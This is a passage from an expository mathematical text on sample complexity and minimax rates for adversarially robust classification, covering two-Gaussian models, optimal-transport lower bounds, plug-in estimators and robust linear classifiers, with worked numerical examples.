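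The gap also doesn't appear in bounds that hold for every distribution. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, measure a class of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. For linear rules of the form sign(w·x), this is d. If some rule in the class has zero robust error, on the order of d/β examples, plus a term for the confidence level, are enough to learn a classifier with robust error β. This holds for every kind of perturbation, and ordinary learning needs as many examples in the worst case, up to a constant factor.

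Schmidt and colleagues asked whether the order-d sample size known for linear rules would still be enough with an adversary at test time, and Hanneke and Shaeiri's result shows that it is. The result is compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound, which, as Hanneke and Shaeiri point out, concerns a specific distribution. The hardest distributions require on the order of d examples with or without an adversary. The two-Gaussian model requires fewer, with one example for accuracy and roughly √d for robustness at a fixed perturbation budget.

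## The exact error at each sample size and the missing logarithm

The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues and the guarantee for the sample-mean classifier differ by a factor of order log d. The lower bound might be too weak, or another learning method might need fewer examples than averaging does. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derived a formula for the least possible robust error after any number of examples. A short calculation from this formula shows that, at least when θ comes from N(0, I), the lower bound has the right order, including the logarithm, and the sample-mean classifier uses more examples than necessary.

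### Pairs of inputs that the adversary can make identical

Suppose the adversary can turn an input with label +1 and an input with label −1 into the same altered input. A classifier has to give that input one label, so it is wrong for at least one of the two originals. With an L-infinity budget of ε, the adversary can do this whenever the two inputs differ by at most 2ε in every coordinate, because it can move both to their midpoint.

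Suppose six equally likely inputs have one coordinate each and the adversary can move each input by up to 0.5. The inputs with label +1 are 1, 2 and 5, and those with label −1 are −2, 0.2 and 1.4. The adversary can move both 1 and 0.2 to 0.6, and both 2 and 1.4 to 1.7. The inputs in each pair have opposite labels, so every classifier gets at least one of them wrong. The pairs share no input, so every classifier makes at least two errors in six. A rule that answers +1 above −1 and −1 below it makes exactly two, on 0.2 and 1.4, so the lowest possible robust error is 1/3.

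With continuous distributions there are no individual inputs to count, and optimal transport takes over. This branch of mathematics studies the cheapest way to match one distribution with another. Here a match costs 0 if the adversary can make the two inputs identical and 1 if not. Let C be the lowest average cost, which is the share of each class that has to remain without a partner. Theorem 1 of Bhagoji and colleagues is then

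least robust error = (1 − C)/2.

In the example, one in three inputs in each class has no partner, so C = 1/3 and the formula gives 1/3 again. For finite sets of inputs, the theorem is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem on matchings in graphs, so it applies directly to a finite collection of images, and Bhagoji and colleagues also use it this way.

The argument about pairs shows that the error is at least (1 − C)/2. It is harder to show that some classifier attains this value. A referee for *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* found that the submitted proof relied on a condition that only discrete distributions satisfy, but noted that the lower bound still held. The published theorem has different conditions. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a simpler proof of a similar result, using a standard duality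 theorem from optimal transport.

In *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, Dohmatob (2020) extends the lower bound to a wider range of attacks and points out that equality can fail for some of them. Equality holds when the attack budget is measured by a distance and every two points have a midpoint, as they do under the L-infinity norm. Whether equality holds in general matters little for two Gaussian clouds, because we can write down a pairing and a classifier that give the same value.

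### The best classifier when the mean is known

Without an adversary, the best classifier is easy to find, because it chooses the most probable label at each input x. This doesn't work for robust error, which depends on the labels given to all the inputs around x. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) give an example with three overlapping Gaussian classes on a line, the middle one with 30% of the inputs and the outer ones with 35% each. The most accurate classifier predicts the middle class on an interval around its centre, but a classifier that never predicts the middle class has a lower robust error.

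For two classes with means θ and −θ, Bhagoji and colleagues solve the problem by considering the kind of attack used in the lower-bound proof. It shifts every point in the first class by −z and every point in the second by z, where z is a vector within the budget, so the means become θ − z and −(θ − z). No classifier can then have an error below Q(‖θ − z‖₂/σ), so the adversary should choose the z that makes θ − z as short as possible.

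Under an L-infinity budget of ε, the adversary can choose each coordinate of z separately. If |θᵢ| is at most ε, setting zᵢ = θᵢ removes the signal in that coordinate. Otherwise, the adversary can move the mean in that coordinate towards zero by ε. The resulting mean is θ soft-thresholded at ε.

A linear classifier with these weights attains the bound. Let w be the soft-thresholded mean. A coordinate with |θᵢ| above ε has a weight of size |θᵢ| − ε. It adds (|θᵢ| − ε)|θᵢ| to the average score, and the adversary can take back ε(|θᵢ| − ε). The difference is (|θᵢ| − ε)², and the sum over all coordinates is ‖w‖₂². Putting this into the formula for the robust error of a linear rule gives

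least robust error = Q( ‖(|θ| − ε)₊‖₂ / σ ),

where the subscript + means that negative entries become zero. This is Theorem 2 for the L-infinity norm and covariance σ²I. The classifier is an oracle classifier, since it requires knowledge of θ.

For θ = (1, 1), σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the oracle weights are (0.5, 0.5), and the robust error is Q(0.71), or 24.0%, as before. If the means are uneven, with θ = (1.5, 0.3), the oracle weights are (1, 0), because the adversary can erase the second coordinate.

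| Weights w | Standard error | Robust error, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.3), the mean itself | 6.3% | 17.3% |
| (1, 0), the soft-thresholded mean | 6.7% | 15.9% |

The second coordinate helps on unchanged inputs, but any weight on it helps the adversary more than the classifier. Bhagoji and colleagues interpret such coordinates as non-robust features, which are useful for ordinary prediction but small enough for the adversary to remove completely. As the budget grows, the adversary can remove more coordinates, and each further increase in ε does less damage. If the coordinates of θ come from N(0, 1) and d is large, budgets of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 reduce the length of the mean to about 65%, 39% and 21% of the original.

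In the earlier case with d = 10,000, σ = 10 and ε = 0.5, soft-thresholding a known θ lowers the robust error from about one in a billion to about one in 20 billion. So the choice between the two rules hardly matters in practice when θ is known, but it matters far more when the learner must estimate θ from a few noisy examples.

The general theorem covers any covariance Σ and any norm. The adversary chooses the shift z that minimises the distance between the means, measured in units of the noise, and the best weights are Σ⁻¹(θ − z). Dan and colleagues later based their adversarial signal-to-noise ratio on this distance. They describe the oracle classifier as the most accurate one for data whose mean has already moved to θ − z. With an L2 budget and covariance σ²I, the adversary shortens θ without changing its direction, so the same classifier is best for every budget. Kumano derives the oracle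 classifier for L2 budgets and uses its error as the benchmark for transformers.

The result also assumes that the two classes are equally common. Dobriban and colleagues prove that when they are not, the soft-thresholded mean still gives the best weights among linear rules under an L-infinity budget. Under an L2 budget, however, the most accurate boundary is no longer the most robust when the classes are unequal.

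### The least error after n examples

The oracle result can still be used when a learner has n examples and doesn't know θ. Suppose again that θ comes from N(0, I). As in the proof of the lower bound, the learner then has to separate two Gaussians with centres m and −m, where m is the posterior mean. The learner can calculate m, so Theorem 2 applies with m in place of θ.

The noise level σ becomes τ, which includes the remaining uncertainty about θ:

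τ² = σ² + σ²/(σ² + n).

The best possible learning method soft-thresholds m and uses the result as its weights. For a given training set, its expected robust error is Q(‖(|m| − ε)₊‖₂/τ). Since m has the same distribution as s·v, where s² = n/(σ² + n) and v is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian variables, averaging over training sets gives

least expected robust error = E[ Q( ‖(s|v| − ε)₊‖₂ / τ ) ].

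This is Theorem 3 of Bhagoji and colleagues in the notation used here, with one correction. Their proof leaves out the learner's remaining uncertainty and in effect uses σ instead of τ. Schmidt and colleagues use the correct variance in their proof. In the earlier two-coordinate example, with one training example, σ = 1 and m = (0.35, 0.05), a budget of 0.2 gives the soft-thresholded vector (0.15, 0) and a least error of 45.1%. With σ in place of τ, the error would be 44.0%. The correction is very small in high-dimensional cases, because τ² is only 1 + 1/(σ² + n) times σ².

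The published version also uses different units. Bhagoji and colleagues set the noise to 1 and give each coordinate of the mean a variance of 1/m, where m is a number, not the posterior mean. Dividing all lengths in the model used here by σ gives their model, with m = σ² and budget β = ε/σ. When σ² = √d, their β²d is therefore ε²√d.

They write the error as the probability that a Gaussian vector with d + 1 coordinates falls in a certain region, where the extra coordinate represents the noise in the new input. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues counts only the part of the region in which the adversary can erase m completely. (Readers of the original should know that the caption of the diagram confuses this part with the case of no adversary, while the main text has it right. The printed definition of the region also needs the extra coordinate to be non-negative, or the error doubles.)

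Counting the rest of the region raises the bound substantially when the noise is high. With d = 10,000, σ = 30, ε = 0.5 and 50 examples, some coordinates of m almost certainly exceed the budget, so the older bound is practically zero. The formula gives a minimum error of 47.5%.

For standard error, ε is zero, so no coordinate is removed and the best weights are m, which points in the same direction as the sample mean. The sample-mean classifier therefore has the lowest possible standard error under this distribution of θ. With d = 10,000 and σ = 10, no method can improve on its error of about 16% after one example.

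### Where the logarithm belongs

Bhagoji and colleagues remark that their formula closes the gap between the bounds of Schmidt and colleagues, but they don't give the resulting growth rate. It follows from a calculation. Keep ε fixed, let σ² = √d, and write the number of examples as

n = Kε²σ² / log d,

where K is a constant. The aim is to see how the value inside Q changes as d grows.

1. Since n is much smaller than σ², s² is close to Kε²/log d. A coordinate of m exceeds the budget when |vᵢ| is above a = ε/s, and a² equals (log d)/K + ε².
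2. For large a, the average of (|vᵢ| − a)₊² is about 4φ(a)/a³, where φ is the standard Gaussian density. The density is proportional to e^(−a²/2), which shrinks like d^(−1/(2K)).
3. Adding up d coordinates and dividing by τ², which is close to √d, gives the square of the value inside Q. Apart from powers of log d, it grows like d · d^(−1/(2K)) / √d, or d^((1 − 1/K)/2).

If K is below 1, the exponent is negative, the value inside Q tends to zero, and the least error tends to 1/2. If K is above 1, the value grows without limit and the least error tends to zero. So the number of examples that the best method needs is asymptotically

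ε²σ² / log d,

or ε²√d/log d at this noise level. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues has the right order for this distribution of θ.

Their Theorem 11 is closer to the truth than Corollary 23. The theorem gives an error near 1/2 for every K below 1/2, because the largest of d standard Gaussian variables is about √(2 log d). The simplified condition in the corollary corresponds to K = 1/8. Dan and colleagues call the bound of Bhagoji and colleagues "slightly improved", which is fair for the lower bound alone, where the improvement is a factor of two.

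The upper bound has more room for improvement. For small ε, the sample-mean classifier needs about (2/π)ε²σ² examples before its robust error falls below 1/2, which is (2/π) log d times the number the best method needs. Corollary 23 and the guarantee of Carmon and colleagues differ by a factor of 32 log d, of which a factor of 8 comes from the lower bound and a factor of 4 log d from the upper bound.

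Averaging is suboptimal because it gives weight to coordinates that help the adversary more than the learner. Given the training data, a weight wᵢ with the same sign as mᵢ adds |wᵢ||mᵢ| to the expected score, and the adversary can subtract ε|wᵢ|, so the coordinate is worth using only if |mᵢ| exceeds ε. With few examples, |mᵢ| is at most ε for nearly all coordinates, but the sample-mean classifier uses them all.

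The table uses the earlier case of d = 100 million, σ = 100 and ε = 0.5. The third column is the formula above evaluated at typical values of the random quantities.

| Examples n | Lower bound from Theorem 11 | Least possible robust error | Robust error of the sample-mean classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 50.0% | above 99.9% |
| 100 | 0% | 49.9% | above 99.9% |
| 200 | 0% | 46.4% | above 99.9% |
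| 300 | 0% | 34.7% | above 99.9% |
| 400 | 0% | 18.8% | above 99.9% |
| 600 | 0% | 1.4% | above 99.9% |
| 2,200 | 0% | effectively 0% | 0.5% |

At n = 300, the best method uses about 340,000 of the 100 million coordinates. The weight has the right sign in only about 70% of these, but there are enough of them for the errors to average out, and their expected signal is larger than the budget.

The threshold has to apply to the posterior mean, which is much smaller than the plain average of the examples. The best method therefore discards every coordinate whose plain average is below ε(1 + σ²/n), which is about 17 at n = 300. Applying a threshold of ε = 0.5 to the plain average would remove only about 7% of the coordinates and leave most of the noise. To set the right threshold, the learner needs to know the budget, the noise level and the typical size of the coordinates of θ, none of which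 the sample-mean classifier needs.

The table also shows how slowly the asymptotic result becomes accurate as d grows. The threshold K = 1 corresponds to 136 examples here, but the best method needs about 620 for a robust error of 1%, or K ≈ 4.6. The powers of log d left out of step 3 still have a large effect at d = 100 million. The sample-mean classifier needs about 2,170 examples for the same error, 3.5 times as many, whereas (2/π) log d is almost 12. With d = 10,000 and σ = 10, the best method needs about 43 examples and the sample-mean classifier about 67, so the choice between them matters less at these sizes than the logarithm suggests.

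For large d, with noise of order d^(1/4) and a fixed perturbation budget, a constant number of examples is enough for accuracy, but the best method needs on the order of √d/log d for robustness. The sample-mean classifier needs on the order of √d, which is more by a factor of log d. These rates are for error averaged over means θ drawn from N(0, I), and a method with a low average error may still do badly for particular values of θ.

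## The sharp rate for approaching the best robust classifier

Dan and colleagues fix θ instead of averaging over it, allow any noise covariance Σ, and give the learner neither θ nor Σ. The adversary's perturbations can come from any closed convex set that is symmetric about the origin, such as the L-infinity cube or the L2 ball, scaled by the budget ε.

While Schmidt and colleagues asked how many examples bring the robust error below a fixed level such as 1%, Dan and colleagues ask how fast a learned classifier approaches the oracle classifier. They measure the distance by the excess risk, the learned classifier's robust error minus the oracle's.

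A method that ignores its data can have zero excess risk for one particular θ, so the rate has to be defined over a class of problems. A method's worst case is its largest excess risk in the class, and the minimax rate is how fast the worst case of the best possible method shrinks as n grows. Comparing worst cases is useful only if the problems in the class are about equally hard, which requires a measure of difficulty.

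### The adversarial signal-to-noise ratio

Without an adversary, the usual measure of difficulty is the distance between the class means in units of noise. For covariance σ²I, this signal-to-noise ratio is 2‖θ‖₂/σ, and the lowest standard classification error is Q of half the ratio. For a general covariance Σ, the length of a vector v in noise units is √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), so a shift of a given Euclidean length is shorter in these units when it points in a direction with more noise.

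This ratio is a poor measure of difficulty under attack. The two earlier means of length 6, one spread evenly over the coordinates and one concentrated in the first coordinate, both have a ratio of 12. Dan and colleagues compare these means in every dimension d, with noise 1 and an L-infinity budget of 6/√d. The lowest robust error for the spread-out mean is always 1/2, but for the concentrated mean it is about 1.4 in a billion when d = 10,000 and the budget is 0.06.

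Dan and colleagues therefore measure the distance after the attack. Let z be the shift within the budget that makes θ − z as short as possible in noise units. The adversarial signal-to-noise ratio (AdvSNR), written r, is twice that shortest length. The oracle classifier's robust error is Q(r/2). When the budget is zero, r is the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio. In the two-coordinate example with θ = (1, 1), σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the ordinary ratio is 2.83 and the AdvSNR is 1.41. Of the two means of length 6, one has an AdvSNR of 0 and the other has one close to 12.

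When the noise in different coordinates is correlated, soft-thresholding no longer gives the best shift. Suppose θ = (1.5, 0.3) and ε = 0.5 as before, but the noise in the two coordinates, each with standard deviation 1, has a correlation of 0.8. On unchanged inputs, the best weights are proportional to (3.5, −2.5). The negative weight subtracts noise that the coordinates share, and the standard error is 1.7%.

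The adversary does best by raising the second coordinate and moving the mean to (1, 0.8), which has length 1 in noise units. Soft-thresholding would move the mean to (1, 0), which has length 1.67. After the adversary's move, the second coordinate adds no information about the label beyond what the first provides. The oracle weights are therefore (1, 0), the AdvSNR is 2 and the lowest robust error is 15.9%. The weights that are best without an attack have a robust error of 24.0%.

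### The plug-in estimator

The oracle weights are Σ⁻¹(θ − z). Dan and colleagues replace the unknown quantities with estimates:

1. Estimate the mean by θ̂, the average of yx over the training examples, and the covariance by Σ̂, the average of xxᵀ minus θ̂θ̂ᵀ.
2. Find the shift ẑ within the budget that makes θ̂ − ẑ as short as possible, using Σ̂ to define the noise units.
3. Use the weights ŵ = Σ̂⁻¹(θ̂ − ẑ).

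Step 2 is a convex quadratic problem, which standard software solves quickly. Kumano shows that under an L2 budget the oracle weights are (Σ + τI)⁻¹θ, where τ is zero without an attack and grows with the adversary's budget. These are the weights of a ridge-type regularised problem, with τ as the amount of regularisation.

The learner has to know the budget and the norm, but not r. It also needs more than d examples, because Σ̂ has rank at most n − 1 and so cannot be inverted when n ≤ d.

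If the covariance is σ²I and the learner knows it, the estimator soft-thresholds the plain average at ε. With few examples, this threshold is far below the one the best method for a Gaussian θ uses, but the two thresholds are close when n is much larger than σ².

### Why the excess risk falls like 1/n

Theorem 3.1 bounds the excess risk of the plug-in rule by a constant times

e^(−r²/8) · r · d/n,

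with probability tending to 1 as n grows. Many bounds in learning theory fall only like 1/√n. The faster rate arises because small errors in the weights have only a second-order effect near the best classifier.

The proof is easiest to follow when the learner knows the covariance and the units make it I. The robust error of the learned rule is Q of (ŵ·θ − ε‖ŵ‖∗)/‖ŵ‖₂, where ‖ŵ‖∗ is the dual norm. For the oracle weights w₀ = θ − z, the value inside Q is r/2. Let δ be the amount by which the learned rule falls short of r/2. An exact identity then gives

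‖ŵ‖₂ δ = −½(‖w₀‖₂ − ‖ŵ‖₂)² + w₀·(ẑ − z) − ½‖ẑ − z‖₂² + ½‖θ̂ − θ‖₂².

The first and third terms cannot be positive, because each is minus a square. The second cannot be positive either, because z is the most damaging shift against w₀, so no shift within the budget has a larger product with w₀. The remaining term is half the squared error of the estimated mean, which averages d/(2n). Since ‖ŵ‖₂ approaches r/2, the shortfall δ is at most about d/(rn).

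The slope of Q at r/2 is −e^(−r²/8)/√(2π), so the excess risk is at most about

e^(−r²/8)/√(2π) · d/(rn).

For θ = (1, 1), σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, this comes to 0.44/n, or 0.44 percentage points with 100 examples. The actual average is about half as large, because only the direction of ŵ matters, not its length.

If the learner must also estimate the covariance, the error in Σ̂ adds a vector of length about r√(d/n) to the last term before squaring. The shortfall then grows to order r·d/n, which is why r appears in the numerator in Theorem 3.1.

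The abstract in the conference record of the same paper, Dan (2020), *Sharp Statistical Guaratees [sic] for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, gives e^(−r²/2) instead of e^(−r²/8). The two agree if r in the record is the length of θ − z, without the factor of 2.

### The matching lower bound

Dan and colleagues prove that no method can do much better by linking each standard problem to a robust one.

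1. Take a standard problem with mean θ′ and ordinary ratio r. Among all shifts within the budget, choose the z with the largest θ′ᵀΣ⁻¹z, and let θ = θ′ + z. Under an L-infinity budget with covariance σ²I, this moves every nonzero coordinate away from zero by ε, so (0.5, 0.5) becomes (1, 1) when ε = 0.5.
2. In the problem with mean θ, the adversary's best shift is this same z, which leads back to θ′. The AdvSNR is therefore r.
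3. By the earlier argument about shifted means, the robust error of any classifier at θ is at least its standard error at θ′.
4. The lowest robust error at θ and the lowest standard error at θ′ are both Q(r/2). Subtracting this from both sides of step 3 shows that the robust excess risk at θ is at least the standard excess risk at θ′.

Robust learning at AdvSNR r is thus at least as hard, in the worst case, as standard learning at ordinary signal-to-noise ratio r. For standard learning, *Minimax Gaussian Classification & Clustering* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2017) proves a lower bound of order e^(−r²/8) · (1/r) · d/n, even when the learner knows that the covariance is I.

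Step 4 of the written proof compares the two risks of a single classifier, but it doesn't address the fact that the robust learner trains on data with mean θ and the standard learner on data with mean θ′. A learner who knows z can turn one data set into the other by adding yz to each input. With an L-infinity budget and covariance σ²I, z depends only on the signs of θ′, so the argument is sound if the learner is given those signs. Knowing them doesn't change the rate when n is large, because a large sample reveals the sign of every nonzero coordinate.

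For an L2 budget, the difference between the data sets does matter. Here z points in the same direction as θ′, so adding it gives a longer mean, whose direction is easier to learn. With covariance σ²I and large n, a direct calculation shows that the robust excess risk is r/(r + 2ε/σ) times the standard one at the same r. The minimax result still holds because its worst case covers all covariances, including noise so strong that the budget is negligible in comparison. For a particular noise level, however, the robust problem can be somewhat easier than the theorem suggests.

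The upper bound for the plug-in rule exceeds the lower bound by a factor of about r², which is small compared with the exponential. Dan and colleagues remove this gap when the learner knows Σ, by showing that the upper bound for the plug-in rule with the true covariance has the same 1/r factor as the lower bound. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) places their result among several later minimax bounds, which differ in the attacks they allow and in the classifier they use as the baseline for excess risk.

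### Where plain averaging stalls

As the sample grows, the sample-mean classifier converges to the rule with w = θ, which is best for unchanged inputs but usually not under attack. When it is not, the classifier's excess risk over the oracle levels off above zero. For θ = (1.5, 0.3), σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, with independent noise, it levels off at about 1.5 percentage points.

Dan and colleagues show the effect in a simulation with 50 coordinates, covariance I and an L-infinity budget of 0.1. In 49 of the coordinates the mean is 0.1, which is exactly what the adversary can erase. In the first coordinate it is 0.1 plus a signal of 0.5, 1 or 2. They train both classifiers on sample sizes that double from 50 to 12,800 and average the excess risk over ten repetitions. The plug-in rule keeps approaching the oracle, while the sample-mean classifier's excess risk levels off at values that follow from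 the formula for linear rules.

| Signal left in the first coordinate | AdvSNR | Lowest robust error | Robust error of w = θ | Permanent excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 30.9% | 37.2% | 6.4 points |
| 1 | 2 | 15.9% | 19.9% | 4.1 points |
| 2 | 4 | 2.3% | 2.9% | 0.6 points |

The simulation uses three settings, r = 0.5, 1 and 2, where r is half the AdvSNR as the paper defines it. For r = 1, a plug-in rule that knows the covariance would have an excess risk of about 0.02 percentage points at n = 12,800.

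The mean in this simulation puts the sample-mean classifier at a disadvantage, because nearly all of the mean's coordinates are useless under attack. If all the coordinates have the same size, soft-thresholding does not change the direction of θ, and the sample-mean classifier converges to the oracle. It converges faster than the plug-in rule, which subtracts part of the signal but keeps the noise. When ε is half the size of each coordinate and the covariance is known to be σ²I, the sample-mean classifier's excess risk for large n is a quarter of the plug-in rule's.

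The stall has almost no practical effect in the setting of Schmidt and colleagues, because the rule w = θ is already nearly perfect there.

Kumano proves a similar limit for simplified transformers trained without attacks. Even with unlimited training tasks and demonstrations, their robust error stays above the optimum by a fixed amount whenever the mean has components in directions with different noise levels. If training includes attacks, the excess risk tends to zero as the numbers of tasks and demonstrations grow.

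### Robust and standard rates on the same data

The two rates share the form e^(−r²/8) · d/n, apart from powers of r, and differ in which ratio takes the place of r. For a given mean, dividing the robust rate by the standard rate gives approximately

exp( (‖θ‖² − ‖θ − z‖²) / 2 ),

with lengths in noise units. The shifted mean is never longer than θ, so the robust rate is never the smaller one. (The printed equation 7 has the two squares in the opposite order, which would make the robust rate smaller and contradicts the sentence that follows it.)

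Under an L2 budget with covariance I, the adversary shortens θ by ε, and the exponent becomes ε‖θ‖ − ε²/2. As long as ε is below ‖θ‖, this lies between half of ε‖θ‖ and all of it. Proposition 5.1 distinguishes three cases:

- If ε is at most of order 1/‖θ‖, the robust rate is larger by at most a constant factor.
- If ‖θ‖ is at least of order log d and ε at least of order (log d)/‖θ‖, the factor can grow like a power of d.
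- If ‖θ‖ is at least of order √d and ε at least of order d/‖θ‖, the factor can grow exponentially in d.

For a mean of length 10, a budget of 0.1 multiplies the rate by 2.7, a budget of 1 by about 13,000, and a budget of 5 by about 2 × 10¹⁶.

The lowest achievable error rises by almost the same factors, so the excess risk changes little relative to it. For the same mean, a budget of 1 raises it from Q(10) to Q(9), a factor of about 15,000. When r is large, Q(r/2) is close to (2/r) · e^(−r²/8)/√(2π). Dividing the known-covariance bound on the excess risk by this value leaves d/(2n), which does not depend on r. By this bound, about 5d examples are enough to come within 10% of the lowest achievable error, with or without an adversary.

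So the large factors apply when the learner has an absolute target for excess risk. A learner who wants to come within a given percentage of the best achievable error needs about the same number of examples in both cases, so the √d gap doesn't appear.

### Few examples and many examples

The rate of Dan and colleagues is consistent with the √d gap but does not reproduce it, because the rate describes what happens as n grows while d stays fixed, and the gap appears when n is far below d.

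The rate holds only once n is large enough, and how large depends on d. At noise of order d^(1/4), a mean with coordinates of size 1 has an AdvSNR of order d^(1/4), so e^(−r²/8) shrinks exponentially in √d. Putting n = 1 into the rate would then give a tiny excess risk for large d, but the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues rules out any useful robustness in that case.

The proof replaces Q by a straight line near r/2. For large r, Q grows by a factor of about e^(δr/2) when its argument falls by δ, so the line is accurate only if δr/2 is well below 1. Since δ is about d/(rn), d/(2n) must be well below 1, which requires n to be much larger than d. If the covariance is unknown, the bound on δ is larger and the requirement is stricter.

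Consider d = 3,072, the number of values in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with every coordinate of θ equal to 1, σ = 4.83 and ε = 0.5. After one example, the sample-mean classifier has a standard (non-robust) error of 1.0%. The AdvSNR is 11.5, and the oracle's robust error is about five in a billion. With the constant set to 1, the rate formula gives an excess risk of 0.25% at n = 1, but the sample-mean classifier's robust error is about 99%.

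| Examples n | e^(−r²/8) · r · d/n | Robust error of the sample-mean classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 58% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.00001% |

The plug-in rule does no better at n = 1. If the covariance is unknown, the rule needs at least 3,073 examples to run. If it is given the true covariance, it discards about 8% of the coordinates after one example, and its robust error is about 98%.

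The rate becomes accurate only when the error is already negligible. With a known covariance and ten examples per coordinate, or 30,720 in all, the rate gives an excess risk of about 2.5 in ten billion, around 5% of the oracle's error. The robust error falls from nearly certain failure to 1% much earlier, at 14 examples.

The ratio of rates also can't be used as a ratio of sample sizes. In this example, the ratio of rates is about 3 × 10²¹, but the sample-mean classifier needs one example to reach a standard error of 1% and 14 to reach a robust error of 1%.

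*Robust Alignment* (2026) suggests that the factor √d/log d between the two sample complexities, taken from the result of Schmidt and colleagues, can also be used to estimate the gap between robust and standard error at equal n. Here the factor is about 7 at every n, but the gap shrinks as n grows. After one example, the robust error is 98.8% and the standard error is 1.0%. After 100 examples, both are below one in a million.

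For standard error, a single formula covers few and many examples. Minsker, Ndaoud and Shen (2025), in *Classification in the high dimensional Anisotropic mixture framework*, build on earlier work by Ndaoud, who showed that the minimax standard error behaves like

exp( −Δ⁴ / (2(Δ² + d/n)) ),

up to lower-order terms in the exponent, where Δ is the length of θ in noise units. When n is much larger than d, expanding the exponent gives e^(−Δ²/2) · (1 + d/(2n)), which has the same relative excess of d/(2n) as before. When n is small, d/n dominates the denominator and the exponent is about −nΔ⁴/(2d).

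When the noise is d^(1/4) and the means have length √d, Δ⁴ equals d. The exponent is then about −n/2, so a constant number of examples is enough for a fixed accuracy. In the d = 3,072 example, the exponent at n = 1 is −2.7, which is consistent with a standard error of around 1% once the lower-order terms are included. The standard version of the d/n rate would give about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ at n = 1, so the rate fails at small n even without an adversary.

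Li and colleagues attach the same condition to their standard rate. The excess risk falls like 1/n "with enough samples", and with too few, even the best classifier that can be learned is close to random guessing. For a fixed d, the excess risk of Kumano's transformers also falls like one over the number of demonstrations, for both standard and robust prediction, with a constant that may depend on d. Their √d gap appears when d grows and the target excess risk stays fixed.

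When d is at least n, the rate can differ from d/n if the noise is concentrated in a few directions. In *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) study standard error for two Gaussian clouds in which a fixed share of the labels is wrong. They bound the length of the best weights Σ⁻¹θ and let the variances along the principal directions of the noise decay. If the i-th variance falls like i^(−2a), with a above 1/2, the minimax excess risk falls like n^(−2a/(2a+1)). If the variances fall exponentially, the risk falls like (log n)/n. Neither rate contains d. Their model has no adversary, and it excludes the case that Schmidt and colleagues assume, where the noise is equal in every coordinate.

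## Rates beyond two Gaussian clouds

The plug-in rule of Dan and colleagues computes its weights from an estimated mean and covariance. If the classes are not Gaussian, those weights may be poor however large the sample. A learner who does not know the distribution of the data has to judge each rule by the errors it makes, and the guarantees for this approach improve more slowly with n.

### Linear rules for data of unknown shape

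In *Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Dohmatob (2024) keeps the linear rule sign(w·x) but drops the Gaussian assumption. The adversary's budget can be measured in any norm. For weights of dual norm 1, the scores y(w·x) must not concentrate at any single value, which is guaranteed if the inputs in each class have a density.

The benchmark is the linear rule with the least robust error. In the two-Gaussian model this rule is the oracle classifier, but for other data it may be poor. If one class surrounds the other, for example, no linear rule separates them well, so a classifier can have zero excess risk and still make many errors.

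If the weights have dual norm 1, the worst attack lowers every score by exactly ε, so the robust error is the probability that the score before the attack is at most ε.

A learner could look for the weights that give the fewest training scores at or below ε. But this count changes in jumps, so gradient methods cannot minimise it. Ordinary learning avoids this problem by minimising a convex loss instead, but Bao, Scott and Sugiyama showed in 2020 that no convex loss leads to the best robust linear rule in general. Dohmatob replaces the jump at ε with a smooth slope of width h and makes h shrink as n grows. The resulting loss is not convex. An optimiser found its minimum in all of Dohmatob's experiments, but there is no proof that it always will.

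If h shrinks fast enough, the excess risk is with high probability at most of order

√(d log n / n),

for all budgets ε, as long as d log n / n tends to zero. The proof has three steps.

1. The excess risk is at most twice the largest difference, over all weights, between the smoothed training error and the true robust error.
2. Random sampling contributes order √(d log n / n) to this difference. This follows from a standard bound, because the sets of examples with scores at or below ε have a VC dimension of at most 4d.
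3. Smoothing matters only for examples with scores close to ε, and the condition on the data limits how many there are.

The adversary does not make the second step harder. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (2018) shows that, for linear rules and norm-limited attacks, the VC dimension is the same with and without an adversary. A learner who could minimise the error count exactly would therefore have the usual worst-case guarantee. Dohmatob's method adds a loss that gradient methods can minimise.

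Hanneke and Shaeiri remove the logarithm and the condition on the data. When the best linear rule has robust error R, their bound on the excess risk is of order √(Rd/n) + d/n, plus terms for the confidence level. If R is close to zero, the d/n term dominates, so the learner gets that rate without Gaussian data.

The method trains a rule on random subsets of the examples, keeping each example with probability 1/2, and combines the predictions by vote. The proof is simplest when R is zero. Each rule then withstands every attack on the examples it was trained on, so it can make mistakes only on examples left out of its subset. Rules from a class of VC dimension d have too few possible patterns of mistakes for such mistakes to be common. If each example is held out in turn, the vote fails on at most 60d of them. However, a vote among linear rules is generally not linear, and the exact version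 of the method needs all 2ⁿ subsets.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, guaranteeing an excess risk of 1% takes 100d examples at the Gaussian rate of d/n, but 10,000d at the rate √(d/n), which doesn't assume Gaussian data. The slower rate is a worst-case guarantee, so Dohmatob's method may do better on Gaussian data. In a simulation with 20 coordinates, a mean of length 1 and noise 1, the method's robust error approached the lowest possible values as n grew from 100 to 10,000. These values are 15.9% without an attack, 24.2% at an L2 budget of 0.3 and 38.2% at 0.7.

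Dohmatob repeated the experiment after setting all negative coordinates to zero, and the error again approached the best level. These data strictly violate the condition on scores, because a rule that uses a single coordinate gives a score of exactly zero to half of the inputs.

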